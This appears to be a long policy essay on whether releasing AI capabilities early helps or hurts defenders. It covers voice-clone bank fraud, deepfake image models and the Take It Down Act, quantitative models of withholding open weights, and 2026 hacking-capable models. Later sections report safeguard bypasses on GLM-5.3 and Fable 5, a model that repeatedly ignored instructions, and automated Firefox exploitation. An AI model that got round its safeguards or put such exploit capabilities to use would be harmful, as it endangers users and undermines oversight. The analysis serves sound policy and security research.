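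Banks adapted mostly by adding more checks. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes banks combining voice with a PIN or a security question, and using software that looks for signs of synthetic speech. It also reports a survey of 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment companies in March and April 2025. A third said they had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes as a result, 47% said they were preparing for them, and 20% had no formal plan. The 47% are evidence against the claim that organisations prepare only after they have been attacked themselves. But voice-cloning tools had been public for two years by then, and executives could easily have overstated their preparations.

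Goldstein and Sattar (2026), in *The voice fraud threat to banking*, report that synthetic-voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024, and that voice fraud in banking rose by about another 30% in 2025. Yet they say many institutions still regard it as an emerging threat. Goldstein and Sattar work for a company that sells fraud detection, so they have an interest in making the threat look large.

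More than three years after Cox's test, some of the largest banks and brokers had not made the change that OpenAI recommended. The case counts against OpenAI's hope that a preview would motivate people to prepare. It also counts against the inoculation argument, because these institutions hadn't acted even though cloning tools were publicly available. Since anyone could already use ElevenLabs, releasing Voice Engine would probably have added little pressure, and withholding it gave customers little protection. Altman pointed out that the technology existed whether or not OpenAI released it.

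The four conditions also seem to conflict here. The journalists' tests did no harm, and Santander could say that voice identification had cost it nothing, so the banks had little reason to change. Exposure severe enough to force them to change would have cost their customers money.

Abolishing voiceprints would not have protected banks from every later use of AI. In October 2026, criminals used AI impersonation to take €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram, as McConvey (2026) reports in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*. If they did this through messages, a bank without voiceprints would have been just as exposed.

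### Sexual deepfakes and the Take It Down Act

With sexual deepfakes, early exposure hurt many people, and legislators responded. Open image models let users generate pictures on their own computers. Users can also fine-tune such a model on photographs of a particular person to produce new pictures of that person, including sexual ones.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, most on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since the site's launch in November 2022. The information attached to many models suggested that their makers intended them for making sexual images. The hosting sites' terms ostensibly prohibited this, but the sites enforced them poorly.

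Nobody knows how many people were harmed. Download counts are a poor measure because one download can produce any number of images and people also share models privately, while some people who downloaded a model may never have made a sexual image with it. The victims, most of them women and girls, had no say in the release of the image models. They can't recall an image of themselves once it has spread, just as a developer can't recall released weights.

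Senator Ted Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act in 2024, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*, and it became US law on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish real or synthetic intimate images of people without their consent (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). Websites and apps had another year to prepare, and since 19 May 2026 they must remove such an image and any identical copies they know of within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency that enforces this part of the law. The civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

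The criminal ban came two and a half years after Civitai's launch, and the duty to remove images came a year after that. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by much less time, so defenders who had to wait this long for a law would first face several generations of stronger models.

The Act does better on the second and third conditions. It applies to an image whichever model made it, so it should remain useful against much better image generators, and it stays in force until Congress changes it. Public alarm about deepfakes may be why it passed, which would fit demand-pull, but legislators did not need experience with AI to write a law with these strengths. The Act also covers real photographs, so it addresses a problem older than image models, and Congress could have passed a similar law before anyone released one.

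The law changed less about the models themselves. It bans publishing the images, so a person who has already downloaded a model can go on making them in private. A website must remove identical copies of a reported image, but the model can quickly produce a different one, which the victim must report separately. The FTC did send warning letters to companies whose tools alter pictures to make people appear nude. When the removal duty took effect, federal prosecutors had won one conviction and recently announced two arrests, according to Inside Privacy's *The Take It Down Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter into Effect*. Three cases are too few to show whether the law has reduced the harm.

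A hosted release might have produced much of the same public debate with fewer victims, because the operator could have blocked many sexual images of real people and improved its filters after each failure.

### Why exposure may fail to build resistance

Early exposure to a weaker model may cause harm that cannot be repaired. A bank can refund stolen money, but nobody can undo the circulation of an intimate image or a death from a released pathogen. The danger may also grow after release, because users can fine-tune the model or connect it to better tools, and the developer cannot withdraw published weights the way a doctor can stop a course of vaccines when a patient reacts badly.

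Lessons from one kind of attack may be useless against another, and this problem is worst in biology. Experience with voice fraud and deepfakes has taught banks to add checks and websites to remove images, but these measures won't slow an epidemic. Even exposure to a weak *biological* capability may teach defenders little. If a model gives would-be attackers slightly better advice but not enough to succeed, there may be no visible attack to respond to. The first visible attack could then be full-scale, as Scott Alexander concedes.

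A defender of early release could reply that the most important lessons are general. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that if the worst misuse comes from technologies that future superintelligent systems invent, specific defenses against hacking or pathogens will matter less than how well society has handled the arrival of advanced AI overall. Wide experience with AI might help by making officials and voters take it seriously. That is plausible, but people can get this experience by using models through a hosted service, so it gives little reason to publish weights that would help somebody make a pathogen.

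People may also get used to a threat without becoming better protected against it. The banks that still call synthetic voices an emerging threat, after a reported twentyfold rise in attacks, may be an example. But a bank that has lost nothing through its voice checks might be either complacent or rightly confident, and it is hard to tell which. Other people adjust by giving something up. Goldstein and Sattar cite surveys in which about 85% of consumers no longer answer calls from unknown numbers. This protects them from some scams, but they may miss a call from their bank about a fraud in progress.

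Attackers learn from weak models too. Goldstein and Sattar report that criminals sometimes use generative AI to test or evade banks' voice-detection systems. Jim Mortensen, a fraud adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, told American Banker that fraudsters would match any capabilities that suppliers of defenses developed. Attackers' skills probably carry over to stronger models more easily than defenders' precautions do. Someone who can fine-tune one open image model can use much the same method on a better one, while a bank may need a new budget and a new supplier to defend against it.

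In the invented example, early release saved a net 10 million when exposure led people to prevent 40% of the later losses. Suppose exposure also makes attackers 20% more effective, so that the strong version would cause losses of 120 million instead of 100 million. Society then loses 10 million to the weak version and 72 million to the strong one. The total of 82 million is 2 million more than it would have lost with a warning alone.

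## Whether withholding delays defense as much as offense

Suppose a defense takes 18 months to build at full effort. A developer withholds the weights of a dangerous new model, but six months later those weights, or a rival's equally capable ones, become public. Defenders work at a fraction *e* of full effort during those six months, and at full effort afterward. By the time the weights are public, defenders have done the equivalent of 6*e* months of full-effort work, so society is exposed for the next 18 − 6*e* months.

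| Effort before release (e) | Exposed period | Month in which defenders finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months | 24 |
| 0.25 | 16.5 months | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 15 months | 21 |
| 1 | 12 months | 18 |

If the developer had published at once, defenders would have finished in month 18, after 18 months of exposure. Withholding therefore delays the attacks by six months and the defense by 6 × (1 − e) months. These delays are equal only if e is zero. If defenders work at a quarter of full effort during those six months, they finish four and a half months later, while the attacks start six months later.

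Half effort before release shortens the exposure by only 17%, but it removes the months in which society would have been least protected. If the harm at any moment is proportional to the work still to do, half effort reduces the total harm by 31% and full effort by 56%. Some defenses give no protection until they are complete, and for those the reductions stay at 17% and 33%.

A six-month delay also matters much more for defenses that are quick to build than for those that take years. Defenders working at half effort during the delay can finish what would take three months at full effort before the weights become available. They would need a three-year delay to finish 18 months' work, and six months would make little difference to a five-year programme.

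The value of e varies widely. Software makers facing a Project Zero deadline fixed about 95% of flaws before publication, while several large banks kept using voiceprints for years after cloning tools became public. As the banks show, defenders may not reach full effort even when a capability is circulating. If they work at half speed after release, immediate publication leaves society exposed for 36 months instead of 18.

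### What postponing harm is worth

Even if e is zero, withholding still makes the harm arrive later. How much that helps depends on what eventually ends the danger. If only the 18-month defense can end it, and nobody starts building it until release, society suffers the same 18 months of attacks half a year later. Economists usually give later harm less weight, but at a discount rate of 3% a year, a six-month delay reduces the weight by only about 1.5%. If something else, such as a new technology, will end the danger on a fixed date, each month of delay removes a month of harm.

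In biology, withholding model weights could save many lives. The blog post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that open-weight models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if such models existed only in closed form, with strong safeguards. Most of the expected deaths come from an added chance, put at somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID, which the post says killed about 30 million people. A 0.1% chance would account for only 30,000 deaths a year, so the estimate depends on a higher probability or on some pandemics being worse. The post describes the estimate as quite uncertain.

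The author expects far better biodefense, perhaps created by much more capable AI systems, to remove the danger eventually. If the date when that happened didn't depend on the release, a six-month delay would save about 50,000 lives in expectation, even if nobody built any defense in that time. Yet the author declines to campaign against releasing such models, because withholding them could also do harm unrelated to misuse. Open weights would help outside researchers work on AI safety and make the public more aware of AI, and the author thinks these effects probably reduce the risk of an AI takeover by enough to outweigh the deaths.

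For hacking, the six months may matter much less. Lambert argued in autumn 2026 that if the weights of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had leaked in April, the result would have looked more like an acceleration of existing risk than a step change, noting that little had visibly changed a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model which he considers equivalent to Mythos. He wrote this before the October disclosures that made him nervous. His comparison is also weaker than it looks. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that selected defenders had already spent months using Mythos to find flaws. A leak in April would have given attackers the model before that work.

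### Who can get a substitute

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) divides attackers and defenders by how easily they can get a comparable model elsewhere, whereas the illustration treats each side as a single group. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal the weights, train their own model on a closed model's answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and attack when it is easy. The defenders are a large, scattered population of software maintainers and organisations, many of which lack the resources to look for a substitute.

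Withholding a capability delays only those who can't get it another way, so it may delay defenders more than the sophisticated attackers it is meant to stop. Like Hugging Face's argument, this one concerns defenders who want to act but lack the tools.

The model assumes that each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute, at a rate of λ per year. Divide a period of t years into n short intervals. In each one, the group fails with probability 1 − λt/n. To be still without a substitute at the end, it must fail n times in a row, which has probability (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−λt), so the group has a substitute by time t with probability 1 − exp(−λt). If the developer publishes the weights at the start, that probability is 1. Publication therefore adds

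1 − (1 − exp(−λt)) = exp(−λt)

to the group's expected capability at time t, if we count having the capability as 1. If the capability is more useful to one group than to another, this figure is multiplied by its usefulness, q.

Commey sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, which means an average wait of about 13 months, and at 0.70 for defenders, which means about 17 months. For opportunistic attackers, λ is close to zero.

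| Time since the decision | Added for sophisticated attackers | Added for defenders | Added for opportunistic attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.70 | Nearly 1 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | Nearly 1 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | Nearly 1 |

After a year, publication has helped defenders more than sophisticated attackers, because more of those attackers than defenders would have found a substitute without it. But it has helped opportunists most, who would have had almost no other way to get the capability, so withholding is most effective against them.

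The defenders' advantage over sophisticated attackers is also fragile. In Commey's baseline, the capability is slightly more useful to those attackers (q = 1.10) than to defenders (q = 0.95). After six months, publication adds 0.68 for the attackers and 0.67 for the defenders. The defenders overtake the attackers only after about seven months, and after a year the figures are 0.43 for the attackers and 0.47 for the defenders.

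Different rates can reverse the result. If λ is 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds 3.7 times as much for attackers as for defenders after a year. A public hosted service might bring the real rates closer to these, because most defenders could start using the AI model immediately. In Commey's model, ordinary defenders have to find a substitute even if the developer offers controlled access to a hosted AI model. This assumption is realistic for a hospital that can't send its data to an outside company, but less so for a programmer who wants to check public code.

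### When quick substitution favours release

Supporters of open weights often say that serious attackers will get the capability anyway. Commey calculates how quickly they would have to get it for release to be better than controlled access.

In simplified notation, let H be the harm that sophisticated attackers would do each year with the capability. Let G be the yearly net gain from release if we leave those attackers aside. It includes better defenses and other benefits, minus opportunistic misuse and a charge for being unable to recall the weights. With a discount rate of ρ, a permanent gain of G is worth G/ρ today. Withholding delays the sophisticated attackers until they find a substitute, which is worth H/(λ + ρ). Release is therefore better if

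λ > ρ × (H/G − 1)

where λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

Suppose H is 100 million a year and G is 25 million. Commey's discount rate is 35% a year, so the threshold is 0.35 × 3, or 1.05, an average wait of about eleven months. The attackers' baseline rate of 0.95 is just below the threshold, so withholding is slightly better. If G were 50 million, the threshold would fall to 0.35, an average wait of nearly three years, and release would be clearly better.

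The threshold exists only if G is positive and smaller than H. If opportunistic misuse and the inability to recall the weights outweigh the benefits of release, G is negative, and withholding is better however quickly sophisticated attackers find a substitute. Release is therefore not justified merely because sophisticated attackers will get the capability anyway. Even if a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding may be worthwhile because it keeps the weights from others who would misuse them.

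The result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3% instead of 35%, with H and G still at 100 million and 25 million, release would be better unless sophisticated attackers had to wait more than eleven years on average. A low rate gives lasting gains more weight relative to a temporary delay. But a rival's open weights might provide much of the lasting gain anyway.

### The chance of a head start

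A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first and publish the weights later. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders early access, though without a promise to publish the weights. Commey notes that this head start for defenders has the same structure as the optimal-delay model for software flaws, except that attackers find a substitute AI model instead of rediscovering a flaw.

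The window gives society a head start only if the selected defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. The probability of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the window in years. The part before the multiplication sign is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The rest is the chance that somebody finishes the race before the window closes.

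In the baseline, μ is 2.5 per year, so defenders take about five months on average, and a one-year window gives them a head start about 70% of the time. But if defenders are slower, with μ at 0.5, and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 4 per year, a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely would barely raise that figure. Commey therefore recommends tying a defender-first release to milestones, such as tested fixes and protected systems.

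Those milestones amount to a readiness condition, which defenders would never meet if the objection is right. Commey's model cannot test this claim because μ, the rate at which defenders deploy protection, is fixed whether or not the capability is circulating. According to the objection, circulation determines that rate. We can add this to the formula by multiplying μ by e, the share of full effort that defenders make during the window.

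| Effort during the window (e) | Chance of a head start, six-month window | Chance of a head start, one-year window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 26% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

If defenders do nothing until the weights are public, no window can give them a head start. At a fifth of full effort, they have about a one in four chance of getting one within a year. Under the formula, even an endless window would raise that chance to only 34%, which is lower than the chance from a six-month window at half effort. A developer may therefore achieve more by getting defenders to work harder, for instance by demonstrating the model or paying for repairs, than by simply waiting longer.

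The baseline's assumption that everyone can use public weights effectively on the day they appear also favors immediate release. When Commey adds delays after publication, immediate release with safeguards beats the defender-first window only if defenders can use the weights effectively sooner than sophisticated attackers can. That is unlikely if, as the objection holds, defenders begin work in response to attacks. If the objection is right about this, it weakens the case for immediate release as well as the case for a window.

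### Four policies, each sometimes the best

Commey compares controlled access and the defender-first window with two kinds of immediate release. In one, the developer publishes the weights with default safeguards, which deter some casual misuse but which sophisticated attackers can remove. In the other, the developer publishes them with minimal restrictions. Each policy is best under some assumptions. The table gives the share of 2,048 input combinations in which each one is best. The thirteen inputs include the rates above and the amount of opportunistic misuse.

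| Policy | Conditions that favour it | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Severe opportunistic misuse and slow substitution by sophisticated attackers | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window, then release with safeguards | Fairly high misuse, but large benefits from wide access | 31.3% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | Moderate misuse | 43.6% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | Very little misuse | 6.8% |

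With the baseline figures, a window of 1.72 years ranks first, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating this length as a recommendation, because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

The shares are also not probabilities that a policy is right, because they depend on the range of values Commey chose for each input. Controlled access wins 7.7% of the time with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. None of the inputs is estimated from data, and Commey lists the time attackers and defenders need to find a substitute among the quantities nobody has measured.

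The comparison suggests that the number of amateurs who would misuse the weights deserves more attention in debates about withholding, which often concentrate on states and organised criminals. In this model, controlled access wins 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest quarter. The speed at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes has a smaller effect, with controlled access winning 25.3% of the time in the slowest quarter and 12.9% in the fastest.

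### Toner's case for using the buffer

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Toner thinks that restricting access to a given capability gets harder over time. Although training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls rapidly. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land is a suspect. She says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

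She therefore wants society to make the most of the adaptation buffer. Companies could build the newest models' abilities into defensive software. Governments could warn the operators of power grids and other infrastructure, help them change their security practices, and plan for recovery after a major attack. She says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these measures as a sketch.

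She would lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability somewhat and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. She values the existing practice of keeping frontier models private for a while. Earlier forecasts give defenders more time without delaying anyone's release. In the opening illustration, if a reliable forecast came six months before the frontier model, defenders would have 12 months before the weights arrived. If they worked at half effort throughout, the exposed period would fall to 12 months, the same as if they had worked at full effort for six.

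Developers sometimes provide such forecasts. In documentation for its Deep Research tool, OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

She admits the buffer may be too short. Infrastructure may be extremely hard to secure. A new technique might also suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, and defenders would then get little or no buffer because nobody could recall those models. If AI advances so fast that society faces several new threats within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She still thinks using whatever time there is would be better than trying to restrict access indefinitely.

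Toner's proposal depends on defenders doing some work during the buffer. She calls for ambitious, large-scale projects and a real sense of urgency, but doesn't explain how organisations would come to feel that urgency before an attack. Premise 1 of the objection is that they won't. She shows why the time is worth using, but doesn't establish how much of it defenders will use.

### How far open models trail at hacking

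The length of the buffer is easier to measure than defenders' effort. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released its first public estimate in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with earlier closed models that performed about as well, and measures the lag as the time between their release dates.

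One of its tests had 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for people with some technical background to problems for experts with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into without help. One range requires 32 successive steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It gives the range result less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. The ranges also had no active defenders, so they don't show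 how the models would do against a well-protected company.

Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months, which Barry published with Jaeho Lee in October, uses an index that combines results from several hacking tests. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160, between the closed models GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). They caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

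The two estimates are closer than they look because they count back from different dates. AISI counts from the open-weight model's release, but Mantell and Stewart count from October, when GLM-5.3 had been out for at least a month. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports, for example, that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier on an index of general ability when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but the lag had grown to 93 days because time had passed.

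A later AISI test suggests that the lag in hacking ability has stayed about the same. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Moonshot model matched a closed model released about five months earlier, in June, on three new ranges with stronger security. The lag may also depend partly on developers' choices. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights. A developer that made no such effort might be closer to the frontier.

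The lag seems shorter for general ability. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Raschka's figures vary more, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release. These indexes are a poor guide to how long defenders have before a particular hacking capability spreads.

A model that lags by a few months can also be much less capable. NIST reports that in a joint test by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and GLM-5.2 completed 11. The best American models averaged 28.5. As long as the weights of those American models remain private, an attacker who relies on downloaded models has a considerably weaker tool.

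When open-weight models catch up, they also tend to make the capability cheaper. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was less capable on the range, so its price isn't directly comparable. Still, open weights may make some attacks profitable that were previously too expensive to try.

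A lag of four to seven months is too short for the 18-month defense in the opening illustration. If defenders worked at half effort during the lag, society would still be exposed for 14.5 to 16 months after the weights arrived. At full effort, it would be exposed for 11 to 14 months. The lag is long enough to fix many individual flaws if defenders know about them. AISI describes it as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Those without access must rely on what others find, or start later.

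Commey's model assumes that each group finds a substitute independently, so its rates leave out the case where a rival publishes an equally capable model. If that happens after about six months, as the measured lag suggests, sophisticated attackers, defenders and opportunists can all download the rival's model on the same day, and withholding no longer leaves the opportunists without the capability indefinitely.

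But not everyone who can download a model can run it. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for Kimi K3, far more than a small hospital or an amateur criminal is likely to own, though either might rent them. Smaller models take longer to catch up with the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's general performance within a year. Attackers and defenders who depend on their own computers may therefore wait several months longer than AISI's figures suggest.

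## What defenders did in 2026 before and after a hacking capability spread

In April 2026, only Anthropic and its chosen partners had a model that could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help. By the end of August, anyone could download one. Each step in between has a date, so we can compare what defenders did before and after it. The comparison is rough, because several developers' models spread at the same time and we don't know what defenders would have done if the weights had stayed private.

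| Date in 2026 | How the capability spread | What defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to partners; OpenAI opens GPT-5.5 to the public | Anthropic's partners start searching critical software for flaws |
| June | Anthropic hosts Claude Fable 5 for three days, then withdraws it; Z.ai publishes the weights of the weaker GLM-5.2 | US federal agencies get new rules on which flaws to fix first; the Five Eyes agencies issue a warning |
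| July | Moonshot hosts Kimi K3 and schedules its weights for release | Google announces faster updates for Chrome |
| August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 on the 14th and publishes its weights two weeks later | Z.ai lists more than 2,400 flaws its models have found |
| September and October | Anyone can run GLM-5.3 | Microsoft fixes a record number of flaws; Mozilla repairs a flaw that Epoch AI found in Firefox, which now updates weekly |

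### Private and hosted models

Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, say Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that uses a flaw to break into a system) from start to finish on its own. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not sell access to it. It gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

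Anthropic warned in its announcement that such capabilities would soon "proliferate, potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely", and it wanted defenders to have a head start. Its partners started looking for flaws without waiting for an open-weight equivalent or an attack that used one. Their work contradicts the claim that defense begins only after a model's weights are released, at least for finding flaws.

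It is less clear how much the model itself helped the partners. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that the security company Aisle claimed to outperform it in several tests. If that is right, defenders could have found some of the 10,000 flaws earlier, and they looked in April because Anthropic had announced a danger and organised a programme around it. An announcement would then have prompted the kind of response that the objection says only attacks prompt. But defenders would also have left findable flaws alone until something alarmed them, much as premise 1 predicts.

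Within weeks, companies were hosting models of this kind for the public. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available, and O'Reilly's *Radar trends to watch May 2026* (2026) reports that some people were calling it "Mythos-like hacking, open to all". On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The model was in the same class as Mythos Preview and had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

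Fable 5 was available for three days. On 12 June, Amazon told the White House about a way around its safeguards, and the White House imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that covered all foreign nationals. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says that complying was so complicated that Anthropic withdrew both products. Tech.co's *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* reports that the government then let about 100 businesses and federal agencies use Mythos 5. A company that had built its security work around Fable 5 would have lost the tool almost at once, whereas it could have kept using weights it had downloaded. This strengthens the case for open weights as a dependable tool, but it doesn't show whether defenders need an attack to get started.

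Government agencies also acted in June, when CISA issued its new rules for ranking flaws, partly with AI in mind. On 22 June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that the danger was only months away. Tom Uren agreed in Lawfare, calling the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Because he expected such models to spread, he wanted governments to improve security before everyone could run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. However, warnings are easy to issue, and Axios reported that infighting in Washington was slowing the preparations.

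By then, people could already download GLM-5.2, a weaker hacking model whose weights Z.ai had published on 16 June. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. But IBM's podcast episode *GLM-5.2* mentions the view that the model was as good as Mythos, or nearly as good, at finding flaws. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued that no single task holds criminals back, but that an AI agent they could run privately might help them with many tasks at once.

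Governments had a little more warning of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot began hosting it on 16 July and scheduled the weights for release by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was written before the weights were released, so the testers could judge the model while only Moonshot had them.

Google announced its changes to Chrome on 30 July. *Stronger with every update* (Google, 2026) explains that language models can find flaws on a scale far beyond human experts, which calls for "new approaches for staying ahead of attackers". It divides the life of a flaw into five stages, from its discovery to when a user restarts the browser with the fix installed. Google aims to make every stage as short as possible.

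Chrome's security team had started much earlier, using language models to improve its automated testing in 2023. Over the next two years, it worked with other Google teams on AI systems that search for flaws. In early 2026, it built a system around Google's Gemini model to search more of Chrome's code. One flaw this system found had been in the code for more than 13 years. The team later made the system work with open-weight models as well as closed ones, so open weights helped these defenders add to work they had already begun.

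### Z.ai's two weeks

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai planned to spend the time testing the model and strengthening its safeguards, while selected security partners used it in controlled environments. Z.ai presented the coming release as a benefit to defenders, writing that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield". It offered to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs, but acknowledged that it would have no control over what people did with the weights.

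On the day of the announcement, Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws that its own models had found in 269 projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. By Z.ai's count, more than 1,000 of them were of critical or high severity, and some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. So even a company committed to publishing its weights did a good deal of defensive work first.

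*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights under a permissive licence after the two weeks. The delay ended after a set time whether or not anyone had fixed anything, so it was not a readiness condition. Under Commey's baseline rates, a two-week window gives defenders a head start only about 9% of the time, compared with 60% for a six-month window. Because the announcement and publication were only two weeks apart, it is almost impossible to tell which one defenders were responding to afterwards.

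### How close GLM-5.3 came to the closed models

GLM-5.3 seems to have been closer to the best closed models at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On building exploits, eWeek reports a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. The gap with the older Mythos Preview was much smaller. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

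CAISI published an assessment on 17 September that rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. This was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

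Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, but granted that it can also help defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it has an interest in this comparison. OpenAI has a similar interest, and its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills three days after Z.ai's announcement. Anyone with GLM-5.3's weights could have removed stronger safeguards too.

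### Six Firefox versions

The most informative test of GLM-5.3 concerned the patch gap, the time between a security fix appearing in public code and reaching users. A published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, so a fast attacker can exploit the flaw against users who don't have the update yet. Such an attack once took considerable time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that, in a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available when each version came out. In each case, an attacker could have read files on a user's computer if the user just visited a web page. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12. No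 provider's safeguards stopped it, including Z.ai's.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, much of it on preliminary tests and on building a realistic environment. A criminal starting from nothing would also have to pay for some preparation, and would then have to get victims to visit the page. Similar attempts on Chrome cost about another $100,000 and failed. Chrome's earlier security work may be one reason, but the experiment was not designed to show that, and Ament and colleagues warn that a stronger open-weight model or better instructions might succeed.

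The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October. Here the weights helped the defense, because outsiders could test a dangerous model without asking its developer for access, and they found the flaw before any known attack had used it. But a developer could have had a withheld model tested in the same way. Anthropic had already shown that Mythos could work out flaws from fixes to Windows, whose source code is private.

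Firefox and Chrome now both ship weekly updates. Ament and colleagues do not give Mozilla's reason for the change. The six Firefox versions they tested came out within 40 days, close to one a week, so Firefox had probably sped up before they published their results.

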